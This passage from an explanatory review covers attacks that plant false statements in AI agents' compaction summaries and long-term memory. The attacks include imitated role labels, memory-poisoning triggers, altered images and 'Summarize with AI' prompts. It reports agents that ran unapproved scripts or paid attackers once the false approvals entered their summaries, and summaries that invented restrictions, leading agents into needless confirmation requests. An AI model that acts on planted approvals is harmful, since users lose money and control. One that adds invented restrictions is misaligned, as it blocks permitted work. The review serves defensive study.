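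Patlan and colleagues suggest that an attacker might reach stored context through poorly protected files on the user's device, third-party cloud storage, or compromised browser extensions. They also cite a publicly accessible database, owned by the AI company DeepSeek, that exposed chat contexts and access keys. That incident shows that outsiders can sometimes reach stored context, but it doesn't show that anyone has used such access to alter an agent's plan.

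An attacker who controls the user's computer or browser may not need to alter the plan, because they can often take the data directly. Plan injection is more useful to an attacker with narrower access, such as permission to edit a shared folder that contains plans but no passwords. This attacker could add a step to a plan that makes the agent act through accounts only the user and the agent can open.

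## What happens to false statements when an agent summarises its history?

An attacker needs write permission to change a stored plan. But when a coding agent runs out of room for its conversation, its own harness writes a summary to replace the conversation. If a false statement gets into the summary, the agent reads it from then on as part of its own record.

Summarising an agent's history is called *compaction*. The harness keeps the conversation as a list of messages, each marked with its role. When the list nears the model's context limit, the harness asks a model to summarise the older messages, often under headings such as goal, constraints, progress and next steps. It then replaces those messages in the context with the summary. If H is the full history and r is the summary, the agent's next action then comes from P(a | r) instead of P(a | H), ignoring any recent messages the harness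 keeps.

An agent summarises, or compacts, its history repeatedly during a long session. SyFI TraceLab, a University of Washington project that analyses coding sessions, counted an average of 4.16 compactions per session for Codex and 2.28 for Claude.

### How a web page's words become the user's

Some harnesses turn the list of messages into one long string before they send it to the summarising model. They put a short text label in front of each message to show who wrote it. A web page can contain text that looks like one of those labels, and after the conversion nothing separates the imitation from a real one. In outline:

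```
history:   [tool result: web page]  ... (imitated user label) setup is approved ...
summary:   Constraints: the user has approved the setup
```

The summarising model records the line because it is meant to record what the user wants, and the line looks like something the user wrote. The harness then drops the web page from the context, which removes the only sign of where the line came from. This is a loss of *provenance*, the record of a text's source.

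Other harnesses send the summarising model the original list, in which the role is a separate field that the text of a web page cannot change. Dabirsiaghi compared the two designs by putting the same false approval into a tool result in nine coding harnesses. Each test used the harness's own summary prompt and method of passing on the history, with three models and five trials per model.

| Harness | How it passes on the roles | Summaries that recorded the approval as the user's |
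|---|---|---|
| pi, opencode, Aider | as text labels | 15 of 15 each |
| OpenHands | as text labels | 14 of 15 |
| Cline | as text labels | 13 of 15 |
| Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Continue | as a separate field | 0 of 15 each |

A language model scored the summaries, and a model from a different family rechecked 18 of them and agreed on all 18. When the history contained no false approval, no summary recorded one. With only 15 trials per harness, a result of 0 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 20%. But the totals, 72 of 75 for one design and 0 of 60 for the other, leave little doubt that the two designs differ.

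The Codex and Continue summaries often included the approval too, but as something the agent had read in a document. The two designs therefore differ mainly in the source the summary gives for the statement.

Another test in the same paper gives a lower figure for pi, between 67% and 69% depending on the model. That test combined trials in which the false statement had an imitated label with trials in which the same words appeared as plain text. Dabirsiaghi also reports the two kinds separately for the models from two of the three companies, where the summary recorded the statement as the user's in 87% of trials with the label and 6% without it. The 67% to 69% figure averages a strong attack and a weak one, and is about what one would expect if three quarters of the trials used the label. The 87% is also consistent with pi's 15 out of 15, because a true rate as low as 80% could produce that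 result.

The comparison also suggests a simple repair, which is for the harness to alter anything in a tool result that looks like a role label before building the string. An attacker would then be left with the plain-text version. None of the harnesses did this when Dabirsiaghi tested them. Dabirsiaghi also tested prompt rules and a check on the finished summary, but neither stopped every case.

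### Does the agent act on the false statement?

A false statement in a summary does harm only if it changes what the agent does. Dabirsiaghi first tested this with a restriction. The history contained an instruction not to touch a folder, the harness summarised the history, and a new agent received the summary along with a task that required editing a file in that folder. The new agent planned to avoid the file in 98% of cases when the user had given the instruction, in 92% when it had come from a tool result, and in 6% when nobody had given it.

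An agent that reviews code could be steered away from a file with a planted vulnerability in this way, although the experiment did not test this. It measured the agent's written plan, not its edits. It also pooled pi with versions of Codex and Gemini CLI that used text labels, which the real products do not. The result therefore shows how agents treat a false restriction once it is in the summary, but it is little evidence of how often one would enter the summary in those two products.

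The acting agent's responses varied more when the false statement was that the user had already approved running a setup script from the internet. The agent ran on GPT-5.6 Terra and could execute commands in an isolated container. The table shows how many times out of five it ran the script.

| Length of the history | False approval | Genuine approval | No approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 26,000 tokens | 5 | 5 | 0 |
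| about 263,000 tokens | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The summary recorded the false approval as the user's in every run at both lengths, so the fall from five to two happened after recording. The fall was the same for a genuine approval, so the agent does not seem to have noticed the forgery. With only five runs in each condition, this is weak evidence that agents treat false and genuine approvals alike, because a result of 2 out of 5 fits any true rate from about 12% to 77%.

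The fall probably happened because the approval is only one line among many in a longer history. GPT-5.6 Terra rated how prominent the approval was in each summary on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average dropped from 5.0 for short histories to 3.0 for the longest. Planting the same line four times in a long history backfired. The agent never ran the script, apparently because the summariser treated the repeats as boilerplate. However, the ratings are not independent, because the same model also wrote the summaries and acted on them.

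### A complete run in a real product

Those experiments used real summary prompts and real models, but the conversations were synthetic and the acting agent was a simple program with no permission checks. Dabirsiaghi also ran the whole sequence in pi itself. A scripted user asked the agent to fix a failing test. The agent fetched a setup guide from a web server, and the user then triggered compaction manually. In the attacked sessions, the guide differed from the clean version by one line.

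The agent did not believe the line when it first read it. In one session, it downloaded the script, read it in full and declined to run it. The summary kept the agent's concerns, including that the script would download a program and register the computer with an outside service, but added that the user had now approved the script. When the user next asked what to do, the agent ran the script within two seconds. In the matching clean session, the agent asked for approval.

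This sequence of refusal, compaction and execution happened in 3 of 6 attacked sessions and none of 5 clean ones. Chance alone would produce a split at least that lopsided about one time in eight. The user's wording after compaction also affected the result. A bare "ok" led to no executions in three sessions, while a mildly urgent message led to executions with and without the attack. The 50% rate was measured with a neutral question, which separated attacked and clean sessions most clearly, so it does not estimate the rate in ordinary use.

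What the agent recorded did not always match what it did. In one session, it cited the false approval as a fact but still refused to run the script. In another, it ran the script although the summary did not explicitly attribute any approval to the user.

The agent seems to have been much less likely to act on a false approval when its own refusal survived into the summary. Dabirsiaghi tested this with histories containing a thorough security review by the agent that ended in a refusal. The summary still attributed the false approval to the user in 27 of 30 runs, but the agent ran the script in only one. In some histories, the attacker's text also imitated the agent's reasoning and claimed that the script was safe. The summarising model sometimes rejected that claim because it did not match earlier tool results, but the model has no similar way to check whether a user really approved something.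 The review in these tests was scripted to be strong, so an ordinary agent's brief refusal would probably protect it less.

Success also depended on the kind of harm. Attempts to make the agent send out passwords or keys never succeeded in the live tests, even with a recorded approval. Claude Opus 5 refused to summarise the attacked history in 10 of 18 trials, and all the executions came from OpenAI models. Some products would block the script even if the agent tried to run it. Codex runs commands without network access by default, whereas pi leaves the decision to the model.

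Dabirsiaghi works at Pixee, a security company with an interest in showing that such weaknesses matter. But the code and raw data are public, and the strongest result, the contrast between the two designs, depends least on the staged parts of the work.

### Repeated summarising

After the first compaction, each new summary condenses a history that includes the previous summary. With repeated rewriting, a false statement might weaken or disappear, or it might become firmer as the surrounding detail is lost.

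Neither happened in the test. Dabirsiaghi ran 54 sequences of five compactions, 18 with each of three summary prompts. Every false statement in a first summary was also in the fifth. With pi's prompt, 67% of summaries attributed the statement to the user in both the first and last rounds. The model was not simply copying, since the wording changed each time and the summaries roughly doubled in length. As in the test with the forbidden folder, only the results for pi describe the real product.

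A developer guide from OpenAI describes summaries as "clean rooms" that correct or omit earlier mistakes. A summariser can do that when the history contains evidence of the mistake. In these sequences, the first compaction removed the tool result that showed the statement was false, so later rounds had no evidence for correcting it.

Giving an agent more work before it summarises its history does not reliably keep a planted detail out of the summary. In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) added up to 64 unrelated tool calls before or after a message that contained an attacker's account number or address. With Claude Code's default summary prompt, the share of summaries that kept the detail stayed about the same or rose.

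### Typed roles are not enough

A harness can also lose provenance when it puts the summary back into the conversation. In a study independent of the nine-harness comparison, Fei and colleagues recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex, and every time the harness inserted the summary as a user message. Codex never attributed the false approval to the user in the comparison above, yet it places the whole summary, including anything copied from a web page, in the user's role.

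This creates a problem for security tools that set an agent's permissions from the user's request. One such tool, Progent, uses a language model to turn the request into a list of permitted actions before the agent starts work. If the latest user message is really a summary, Progent bases the list on text the user did not write.

Fei and colleagues tested this with a simulated banking agent. The user gave the landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. The attacker had written the notice, which gave a different account number as plain information and contained no command. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. When Progent worked from the user's words, it never permitted a payment to the attacker's account. When it worked from the summary, it permitted such a payment in 91% of cases with GPT-4o writing the list and 59% with GPT-5.5. An agent using GPT-5.4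 mini, given the summary and the list made from it, paid the attacker in 33 of 80 runs.

The summary recorded two account numbers, one from the user and one from the notice, without making clear enough which one the user had chosen. Every detail in it could be accurate, and no imitated label was involved.

Newer models are much better at spotting planted commands than planted facts. In a related test, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5 wrote 220 summaries that kept an account number or address from an injected command, and they marked it as suspicious in 219. When the attacker presented the same kind of detail as if it were ordinary information, the models usually kept it without a warning.

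Fei and colleagues prove that better judgement cannot fully solve this. Suppose a program sees only text, with no separate record of who wrote it. Let p_L be the probability that it permits an action based on a legitimate record, and p_A the probability that it does so when an attacker wrote the record. Then

p_L − p_A ≤ D

where D measures how different the two kinds of text are, from 0 if they have exactly the same distribution to 1 if a reader could always tell them apart. (Statisticians call it the total variation distance.) An attacker who imitates a real notice perfectly makes D zero. The program must then accept the false notice as often as it accepts real ones, or reject real ones as often as false ones. A planted command is easier to reject because real notices seldom contain commands addressed to an AI model, which makes D large.

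Some products have begun to label summaries differently. On 15 October 2026, OpenAI changed the input to Guardian, a component that reviews Codex's actions. After compaction, Guardian now sees summaries attributed to the assistant instead of the user. Fei and colleagues edited a stored summary to present a payment to the attacker as the user's unfinished task. Guardian approved the payment in 5 of 33 cases before the change and in none of 33 after it. The documentation for OpenClaw, the agent with persistent workspace files, describes a handoff to Codex that quotes summaries as earlier context and keeps them separate from the current request.

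These changes identify a summary as a summary but do not restore the source of each statement inside it, so an agent could not use them to tell which of two account numbers came from the user. Dabirsiaghi reported the problem with imitated labels to the developers of all five affected harnesses before publishing.

### What summaries get wrong without an attacker

Summaries can also contain false statements that nobody planted. Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, studied a coding session in pi that went wrong after compaction. The user wanted to copy text from a terminal without stray line breaks. The agent, running on the open model Qwen3.8-27B, had worked out how an extension could intercept the terminal's copy function and had decided to build one. After compaction, it built a workaround instead and told the user that the original approach was impossible.

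The researchers restarted the session many times from just before compaction and changed only the compaction method. They counted how often the agent went on to build what it had decided on.

| Method | Runs that kept the original direction |
|---|---|
| No compaction | 15 of 15 |
| transparent-compact-pi, which keeps the agent's visible text word for word | 24 of 35 |
| pi's default summary | 13 of 35 |
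| pi-vcc, which keeps a shortened record without using a model | 12 of 35 |

pi-vcc avoids a model-written summary, but it did no better than the default. It keeps the agent's own explanations only for the most recent part of the session. The more successful method keeps all of these explanations and a short record of every command, and gives the agent a tool for searching the original history.

Of the 35 default summaries, 26 included the unqualified claim that the copy function could not be intercepted. The agent had reached the opposite conclusion, but only in its reasoning, which pi does not pass to the summarising model. After compaction, agents often accepted the claim as settled, and some said they had confirmed it themselves. They were more careful with claims they could test quickly, such as how the terminal handled trailing spaces.

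Whether the false verdict caused the change of direction is less clear. In the Qwen runs, the summary's claims about the copy function had no clear link to whether the agent kept its plan, and several agents overcame a strongly negative summary by rereading the code. With GPT-6.1 Terra, the agent kept its direction in none of 20 runs with the default summary and in 14 of 20 with a version of transparent-compact-pi that could not retrieve earlier reasoning. All 20 default summaries described the work as a finished investigation that had found no way in.

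Woolford and Suzuki designed transparent-compact-pi themselves, but they registered their predictions in advance and used scorers who did not know which method each run had used. The bigger limit is that every run starts from the same session, chosen because compaction had already failed in it, so the results show how a summary can lose a decision but don't measure how often this happens.

*Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) traced each of 35 failed agent runs to the action that caused the failure. In 29 of the runs, that action carried out a specific entry in the summary. An agent that works from a summary will also follow its entries when it succeeds, so this count does not show that summaries caused most of the failures.

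Removing the false sentence and running the agent again is a more direct test of cause. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, did this with small open models on synthetic office and coding tasks, each with a fixed list of permitted actions. In one set of about 2,100 summaries, 0.1% of those by Qwen3-8B and 1.3% of those by gpt-oss-20b claimed a permission that did not exist. Invented restrictions were more common, at 1.2% and 2.4%. These figures are minimums because AI readers examined only the summaries that a simple program had flagged.

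The false permissions often arose in ordinary ways. For example, someone approved an action and later withdrew the approval, but the summary mentioned only the approval. When Chu replaced the false permissions with neutral filler, the number of runs with an unauthorised action fell from 24 to 7 out of 120. With the full history, no runs had an unauthorised action. Chu pooled those runs only after seeing the results, and in a later set the fall was smaller, from 17 to 11 out of 48.

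Removing invented restrictions had little effect in the main planned test. Agents asked for unnecessary or misdirected confirmation in 126 of 148 runs with the original summary and 119 of 148 without the false sentence. This looks very different from the false restriction that kept agents away from a folder in 92% of cases, but in that test the agent had no other reason to avoid the folder. In many of Chu's tasks, the agent had earlier asked to act on the wrong file or page and been refused. After the false rule was deleted, the agent still lacked the name of the right file or page. When Chu replaced the rule with the true permission, including the correct target, the number of runs with a confirmation request fell to 43.

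Many of the invented restrictions in the early tests began before compaction, when the agent guessed in its reasoning that an ordinary action might need approval. The system instructions stated only that some actions need approval. Chu changed that sentence to specify that an action needs approval only if the rules or the user's request call for it. On new tasks, the share of summaries with an invented restriction fell from 1.8% to 0.3%, and agents still asked for the approvals they needed about as often as before.

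## How do false memories shape later sessions?

A compaction summary normally lasts only as long as its session. Many assistants also keep a *long-term memory*, a store of notes they carry from one session to the next, so a false note can outlast the conversation it came from.

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, describe an office assistant that reads its user's email. An attacker writes that a colleague's address has changed, and the assistant makes a note of it. When the user later asks the assistant to email that colleague, the message goes to the attacker. The user's request is genuine, and by then the only trace of the attacker in the conversation is the assistant's note.

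For this attack to succeed, the assistant has to write the false note, retrieve it in a later session and then act on it. The overall success rate is the product of three rates:

P(success) = P(written) × P(retrieved | written) × P(acted on | retrieved)

In a hypothetical example, an assistant saves 80% of an attacker's false notes, retrieves half of those when they are relevant, and acts on 60% of the ones it retrieves. The attack then succeeds 24% of the time (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24). Another assistant might save every false note but retrieve only 10% of them and act on 30% of those, so the attack would succeed 3% of the time, an eighth as often, even though this assistant saves more of the notes.

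Published figures do not always separate retrieving a false note from acting on it. Torres and colleagues report that their emails put a false note into memory about 98% of the time and that the notes "activated" about 60% of the time, averaged over five agents. Their term "activated" covers both retrieval and action, so readers can't tell from the figures which step stopped the remaining attacks.

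### How notes get into memory

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four ways agents come to write notes. An agent may obey an explicit instruction to remember something. It may have a standing instruction to save whatever it judges useful. It may save a summary when its context fills up or the session ends. Some agents also turn a finished task into a *skill*, a saved procedure that they follow when a similar task comes up. An outsider can exploit all four through a web page, document or email, without access to the memory itself.

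The researchers tested attacks on OpenClaw and on Hermes, another open-source agent with long-term memory. In each test, the agent encountered the attacker's text during an ordinary task. The researchers then inspected its memory and asked a related question in a new session. The "overall" columns in this table show the writing rate multiplied by the share of written notes that changed the agent's later behaviour.

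| What the attacker's text does | OpenClaw: written | Acted on, if written | Overall | Hermes: written | Acted on, if written | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the agent to remember something | 18.3% | 44.2% | 8.1% | 42.7% | 86.3% | 36.8% |
| Does so once the user gives a common reply, such as agreeing | 67.9% | 13.8% | 9.4% | 76.0% | 92.8% | 70.5% |
| Repeats a claim so that a summary keeps it | 45.1% | 11.3% | 5.1% | 85.2% | 69.9% | 59.5% |
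| States a false fact as ordinary information | 8.3% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 64.5% | 42.1% | 27.2% |
| Describes a past success that never happened | 31.7% | 11.7% | 3.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% | 26.0% |
| Adds a harmful step to a task that becomes a skill | not applicable | not applicable | not applicable | 58.3% | 61.7% | 36.0% |

On OpenClaw, the delayed command entered memory almost four times as often as the direct one, but their overall success rates were nearly the same. Comparing only how often each was written to memory would make the delayed command look far more dangerous.

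Hermes did worse than OpenClaw at both stages. Its standing instruction to save information is broader, and it summarises its memory after only 2,200 characters, which an attacker's text can easily help it reach. It also copies its memory into the system instructions at the start of every session, so it retrieves a false note automatically, whereas OpenClaw reads its memory only when the agent decides to search it.

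Both agents ran on the same open model, GPT-OSS-120B, and other models might behave differently. For email, Slack and web browsing, the researchers gave the agent the attacker's text in a labelled block instead of letting it fetch the text with a tool.

The tests may understate the danger of a corrupted skill, because they covered only one later session. Hermes revises its skills as it uses them and treats steps that ran without error as confirmed. Dash and colleagues argue that later steps could come to depend on a harmful step, which would make the harmful step harder to remove.

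### One instruction, many later tasks

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tests agents over a longer period, using 155 sequences of tasks that each last 3 to 60 sessions and cover office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. In the main test, the researchers added one malicious instruction to something the agent read in the first session, such as a document or message. The attacker did nothing after that. Each new session began with only the user's request and whatever the memory system retrieved in the agent's context.

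The attacker's aims were modest, such as transferring $10, sending a short email or recommending a particular hotel. An agent might be more careful with a note containing an obviously dangerous request.

The table shows results for five memory systems when an agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna worked within one domain. The retrieval column covers all later tasks, including those where the agent never wrote the instruction down. Multiplying the retrieval column by the next one therefore gives the share of all later tasks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted.

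| Memory system | What it stores | Written | Retrieved | Acted on, if retrieved | Share of later tasks | Share with optimised text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | linked notes on whole sessions | 98.9% | 89.8% | 23.4% | 21.0% | 44.0% |
| Memora | facts linked to full records | 97.9% | 86.2% | 23.7% | 20.4% | 29.8% |
| Letta | notes that are always in view, plus an archive | 98.9% | 64.9% | 23.6% | 15.3% | 46.3% |
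| Mem0 | extracted facts | 60.8% | 56.7% | 13.9% | 7.9% | 21.0% |
| Graphiti | a network of facts, plus full records | 98.4% | 33.4% | 23.2% | 7.8% | 9.3% |

Four of the five systems stored the malicious instruction almost every time, counting cases where only part of its meaning survived. They differed mainly in retrieval. Graphiti keeps a full record of each session, but its search returns only the facts it has extracted. In one inspected banking run, the record contained the instruction word for word, but the search results omitted it. In Memora, a harmless fact can link to the full record of a poisoned session, so retrieving the fact can also retrieve the instruction. The systems also retrieved different amounts of text, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of how they store it.

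For the last column, another model repeatedly rewrote the malicious text, using a description of the memory system and feedback from practice tasks. With Letta, rewriting raised the retrieval rate only from 64.9% to 72.2%, but the rate of acting on a retrieved instruction rose from 23.6% to 64.1%, so the attack improved mostly because the text became more persuasive.

How often an agent acts on a note also depends on its model. With the same optimised text in Letta, GLM-5.3 Flash had the instruction in its context for every later task and acted on it in 15.1% of them. GPT-5.4 mini acted on 6.0% of the instructions it retrieved.

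A false note can also multiply. If an agent retrieves the instruction and carries it out, the memory system stores the record of that action as another note. With A-MEM, 40% of the retrievals included at least one such later copy when the original text was used, and 63% did with the optimised text. Yang and colleagues suggest that several notes with the same content can look like an established requirement.

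These tests started with an empty memory, which favours the attacker. When the researchers first filled the memory with about 48 ordinary conversations and mixed tasks from all four domains, there were far more memories to retrieve besides the instruction. Letta's retrieval rate fell from 55.7% to 7.9%, and its agent never acted on the instruction. The attack succeeded most often with Memora, in 5.3% of later tasks. But the agent with Memora did what the attacker wanted at least once in 45.2% of the sequences, which averaged 22 tasks each. A low rate per task can still matter because an attacker may need only one success, such as a bank transfer.

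### False facts about the user

An attacker can plant a false fact about the user instead of an instruction. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) calls this *sleeper memory poisoning*. For example, a document might lead an assistant to record that the user prefers a certain brand of drink, or always wants exported files uploaded to a certain address. The note has no effect until a conversation turns to drinks or exports.

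The researchers used a language model to develop a reusable template that could plant many different false facts through many kinds of document. They tested it on 700 pairs of a document and a false fact, 500 aimed at changing what the assistant said and 200 at changing how it used tools. They measured retrieval and later behaviour separately on 400 of the false facts, placing each in a memory that also held harmless notes.

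The table gives results for three models. In these tests, the assistant decided what to remember, and the later request was related to the false fact.

| Model | What the false fact should change | Written | Retrieved | Acted on, if retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | conversation | 99.4% | 94% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 | actions | 97.0% | 98% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | conversation | 64.2% | 91% | 69% |
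| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | actions | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | conversation | 88.6% | 90% | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | actions | 67.0% | 95% | 89% |

GPT-5.4 recorded nearly every false fact meant to change its conversation but used fewer than half of those it retrieved. Claude was much better at keeping out false facts meant to change its actions, often by explicitly refusing to record them. But once such a fact was in memory, Claude acted on it 60% of the time.

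The product of the three rates in a row only approximates the overall rate, because Pulipaka and colleagues did not measure the later steps on the same notes that had passed the writing step. For actions, GPT-5.4's rates multiply to 79%, but when the researchers combined the steps attack by attack, no model exceeded 66% and the lowest rate was 3%.

When the later request had nothing to do with the false fact, the combined success rate was at most 5%. This was partly because a separate model selected which notes to retrieve and usually left out irrelevant ones. According to the researchers, ChatGPT places all its memories in the context, so it would lack this filter and the model would have to ignore irrelevant notes by itself.

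How often models recorded false facts also depended on the harness and the attack template. GPT-5.5 recorded almost every false fact in a harness modelled on ChatGPT, but fewer in those modelled on Claude's and Gemini's products. With an older template, which hid the request in a fake user review, GPT-5.4 recorded only 3.0% of false facts about conversation.

The researchers also tried some attacks by hand in the real web interfaces of ChatGPT and Claude. The false fact entered memory in 24 of 25 attempts on each. They chose attacks that had already worked in their main tests, so the figures show that these attacks also work on the real products but don't measure how often a new attack would succeed. The manual tests covered only the step of writing the false fact to memory.

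### Memories that keep only selected facts

Some memory systems, such as Mem0, LangMem and A-Mem, use a language model to pick out or summarise what seems important in a conversation, and store that in new words instead of the original text. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this process defeats older attacks, then shows how an attacker can get around it.

The older attacks attach a trigger phrase to a false statement, so that the agent retrieves the statement whenever the phrase appears in a later request. Selective storage can break this connection, because the memory system may drop the trigger as irrelevant, store it separately from the false statement, or reword it so that a later request no longer matches.

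An existing attack called AgentPoison succeeded in 72% of trials on a personal assistant that stored everything word for word, but in only 2% when the assistant used Mem0. When a false statement was planted with no trigger, Mem0 stored it 97% of the time but never retrieved it for the test questions, so the attack always failed.

MemPoison makes the trigger look like a name because language models tend to keep names unchanged when they rewrite text. It then links the name to the false statement in one sentence, so the memory system stores them together.

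The attack also exploits how these systems search. They convert each text into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and retrieve the notes whose embeddings are closest to that of the user's request. The researchers adjusted the trigger until texts containing it had embeddings close to one another and far from those of ordinary notes. As a result, the systems retrieve the false note when a request contains the trigger, but usually not otherwise.

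When a request contained the trigger, this attack succeeded 95% of the time against the assistant with Mem0, even though the memory already contained 2,000 harmless notes. The attacker has to get the trigger into a later request, perhaps by hiding it in a document that the user asks the agent to read. In the tests, the researchers planted the note by talking to the agent directly. An attacker could do this with an assistant that a team shares, but would need another way to plant the note in a private one.

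The attack was less reliable on Hermes, where the same model decides what to remember and later answers the user. It succeeded every time with three of the seven models tested and 71% of the time with GPT-5.4, but only 12% of the time with Claude Opus 4.6. When Claude only answered questions and Mem0 managed the memory, it succeeded 88% of the time. Wang and colleagues conclude that safety training may help a model more when it decides what to store than when it uses notes already in its memory.

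The results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in *Hidden in Memory* fit that explanation, since that model also rejected most false facts about actions but often used them once they were in memory. However, its writing rate for those facts stayed low, at 5.5%, even when a separate memory manager did the writing, which complicates the explanation. The manager had access to Claude's reply as well as the document, so a sceptical reply may have influenced what it stored.

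### Memories planted by an image

An attacker may not need to write any text. Bouzidi and colleagues altered photographs that a user shares with an assistant, making changes too small for people to notice. An assistant that gives dietary advice, for instance, might store a false memory that a meal was free of an allergen shown in the original photograph.

The researchers did not need access to the assistant's model or its memory. They altered each photograph until three public image encoders treated it like a different picture they had chosen, and relied on the assistant's encoder making the same mistake. The memory stores the photograph with the surrounding conversation and, in some cases, a caption that a model wrote from the altered image. The attacker still needs to alter the photograph before the assistant receives it, for example by compromising the service that hosts it.

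Five memory systems were tested in two situations, with GPT-4o answering the questions. When the conversation already described the event in the photograph, the assistant's answer resembled the attacker's picture in 61.6% of cases. When the photograph introduced a new topic, the assistant repeated the attacker's false claim in 58.4% of cases.

The attack made the assistant lose about 17% of its correct answers, and the 61.6% figure is not the share of questions it answered wrongly. The loss was limited because the assistant could often rely on what the user had written. This matches the earlier results on web agents, where accurate text near an altered product photograph made the attack less effective.

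For photographs on a new topic, the researchers also recorded how often the memory system retrieved the false record.

| Memory system | Retrieved | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| NGMemory | 100.0% | 81.3% |
| MuRAG | 100.0% | 75.0% |
| UniversalRAG | 93.8% | 56.3% |
| AUGUSTUS | 62.5% | 43.8% |
| Mem0 | 87.5% | 37.5% |

Mem0 retrieved the false record more often than AUGUSTUS did, but the assistant repeated the claim less often with Mem0. The differences between systems are uncertain because each system seems to have been tested on only 16 questions (every percentage in the table is a multiple of one sixteenth). The gap between 81.3% and 37.5% is probably real, but 43.8% and 37.5% differ by a single question.

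For comparison, the researchers put the attacker's chosen picture into memory without disguising it as the user's photograph. This succeeded 67.9% of the time in the first situation, only slightly more often than the altered photographs did.

None of these studies tested false memories on a physical robot. Bouzidi and colleagues mention robots as one use for agents with visual memory, and Wang and colleagues mention a self-driving car that brakes suddenly, but both tested only software agents. The closest evidence is the BALD attack on a driving agent that consulted a poisoned database of past experience. That test used recorded data and did not examine how false entries get written to memory, because the poisoned entries were in the database from the start.

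### Cases outside the laboratory

Companies have already tried to plant memories in other people's assistants. Microsoft (2026) describes websites with a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's assistant with a pre-filled prompt. The prompt contains instructions to summarize the page and to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft calls this *AI recommendation poisoning*.

Over 60 days, its researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies. The companies were real businesses in fields including health, finance and law, and one sold security products. Some asked the assistant to memorise whole passages of advertising. Free software lets a website owner add such a button without writing the request themselves.

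Unlike in most of the laboratory attacks, the assistant receives the request as the user's own message, so even a harness that carefully tracks roles would attribute it to the user. Visitors can see the full address by hovering over the button, but few are likely to read it.

Microsoft's report counts attempts but does not measure how often assistants stored the request or later recommended the company. Its examples of harm, such as a firm choosing the wrong cloud provider, are hypothetical. The effect varied between assistants and over time. In several cases, Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported in its own assistant, Copilot.

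In 2025, Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated a more harmful attack, but only on a system it had built. The team set up a travel assistant with Amazon's Bedrock Agents service, which summarises each session and can keep the summaries for up to a year. A user gave the assistant a link to a malicious web page. Hidden text on the page imitated the markers that separate the conversation from the instructions in the summarising prompt, much like the imitated role labels in coding agents.

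The assistant showed nothing unusual during that session because the hidden text targeted the summariser. The summary contained the attacker's instructions from the web page, and the service placed it among the system instructions of later sessions, where text has the most authority over the model. When the user returned several days later to book a trip, the assistant completed the booking and also sent the details to the attacker's server.

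Unit 42 reports one working demonstration of this attack and gives no success rate. The team left Amazon's optional protection against prompt attacks switched off. Amazon replied that switching it on is effective, and Unit 42 agrees that Bedrock's built-in protections can stop this particular attack.

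## Can a robot's text be checked against its instruction and its camera?

A robot's reasoning text is easier to check than a software agent's stored memory. A false memory can outlast the web page or email it came from, which leaves a later session with nothing to compare it to. When GraspVLA writes a box around the knife instead of the carrot the user asked for, the request and the camera image are still available, so another program could compare the box with them before the arm moves. This is a *consistency check*, a test of whether an intermediate text agrees with a raw input or with the action that follows it.

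Instruction filters, confirmation prompts, refusals and human approval are common safeguards that examine what the user asked for. Trinh and colleagues point out that none of them checks the reasoning chain.

### Three comparisons

A check can compare the text with the instruction, the text with the image, or the action with the text. The table shows which problems each comparison could reveal if the checker made no mistakes.

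| What has gone wrong | Text with instruction | Text with image | Action with text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text names the wrong object, which is on the table | yes | no | only if the robot ignores the text |
| The text names an object that is not there | yes | yes | only if the robot does something else |
| The text names the right object but puts it in the wrong place | no | yes | only if the robot ignores the text |
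| The instruction itself is false | no | only if it names something absent | no |
| The movement changes but the text does not | no | no | yes |

If a robot writes "pick up the knife" and there is a knife on the table, the camera image cannot show that the text is wrong. Only comparing the text with the instruction can show that the user wanted something else. If an attacker has changed the instruction too, that comparison also fails, because the robot writes its text from the false instruction and the two agree.

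Comparing the action with the text can raise false alarms. In three of the five stove episodes described earlier, this check would have stopped a robot that was correctly turning on the stove.

A robot's text can also differ from its instruction for good reasons. The robot that packs a suitcase for London writes a subtask about a rain jacket, which the user never mentioned. The jacket makes sense only given the weather forecast, so a checker that is given just the request and the subtask could flag good planning as an attack.

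### Detectors for the printed patterns

Huang and colleagues, who designed the patterned tablecloth, also built a detector for each of the three models they attacked. The detectors for GraspVLA and MolmoAct both locate the object named in the instruction in the camera image. GraspVLA's detector does this with a separate vision model, then compares the resulting box with the one GraspVLA wrote. MolmoAct writes a path, and its detector tests whether that path fits the box around the requested object.

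InstructVLA writes its subtasks in words, so its detector doesn't need an image. A small language model scores how close each subtask is in meaning to the instruction.

The table compares these detectors with GPT-5 doing the same job. The GPT-5 figures follow from the differences that Huang and colleagues report.

| Model | Attacks rejected | Clean cases accepted | Time per check | Attacks rejected by GPT-5 | Clean cases accepted by GPT-5 |
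|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraspVLA | 92.5% | 87.0% | 202 ms | 93.8% | 75.0% |
| MolmoAct | 87.4% | 77.0% | 114 ms | 79.4% | 82.8% |
| InstructVLA | 91.9% | 86.1% | 3 ms | 100% | 95.5% |

GPT-5 was clearly better than the small detectors at comparing two pieces of text. Results were mixed on boxes and paths, and GPT-5 wrongly rejected a quarter of GraspVLA's clean boxes. The small detectors are fast enough to run while the robot works. InstructVLA takes about 1.3 seconds to produce its output, so a 3-millisecond check adds 0.2% to that time.

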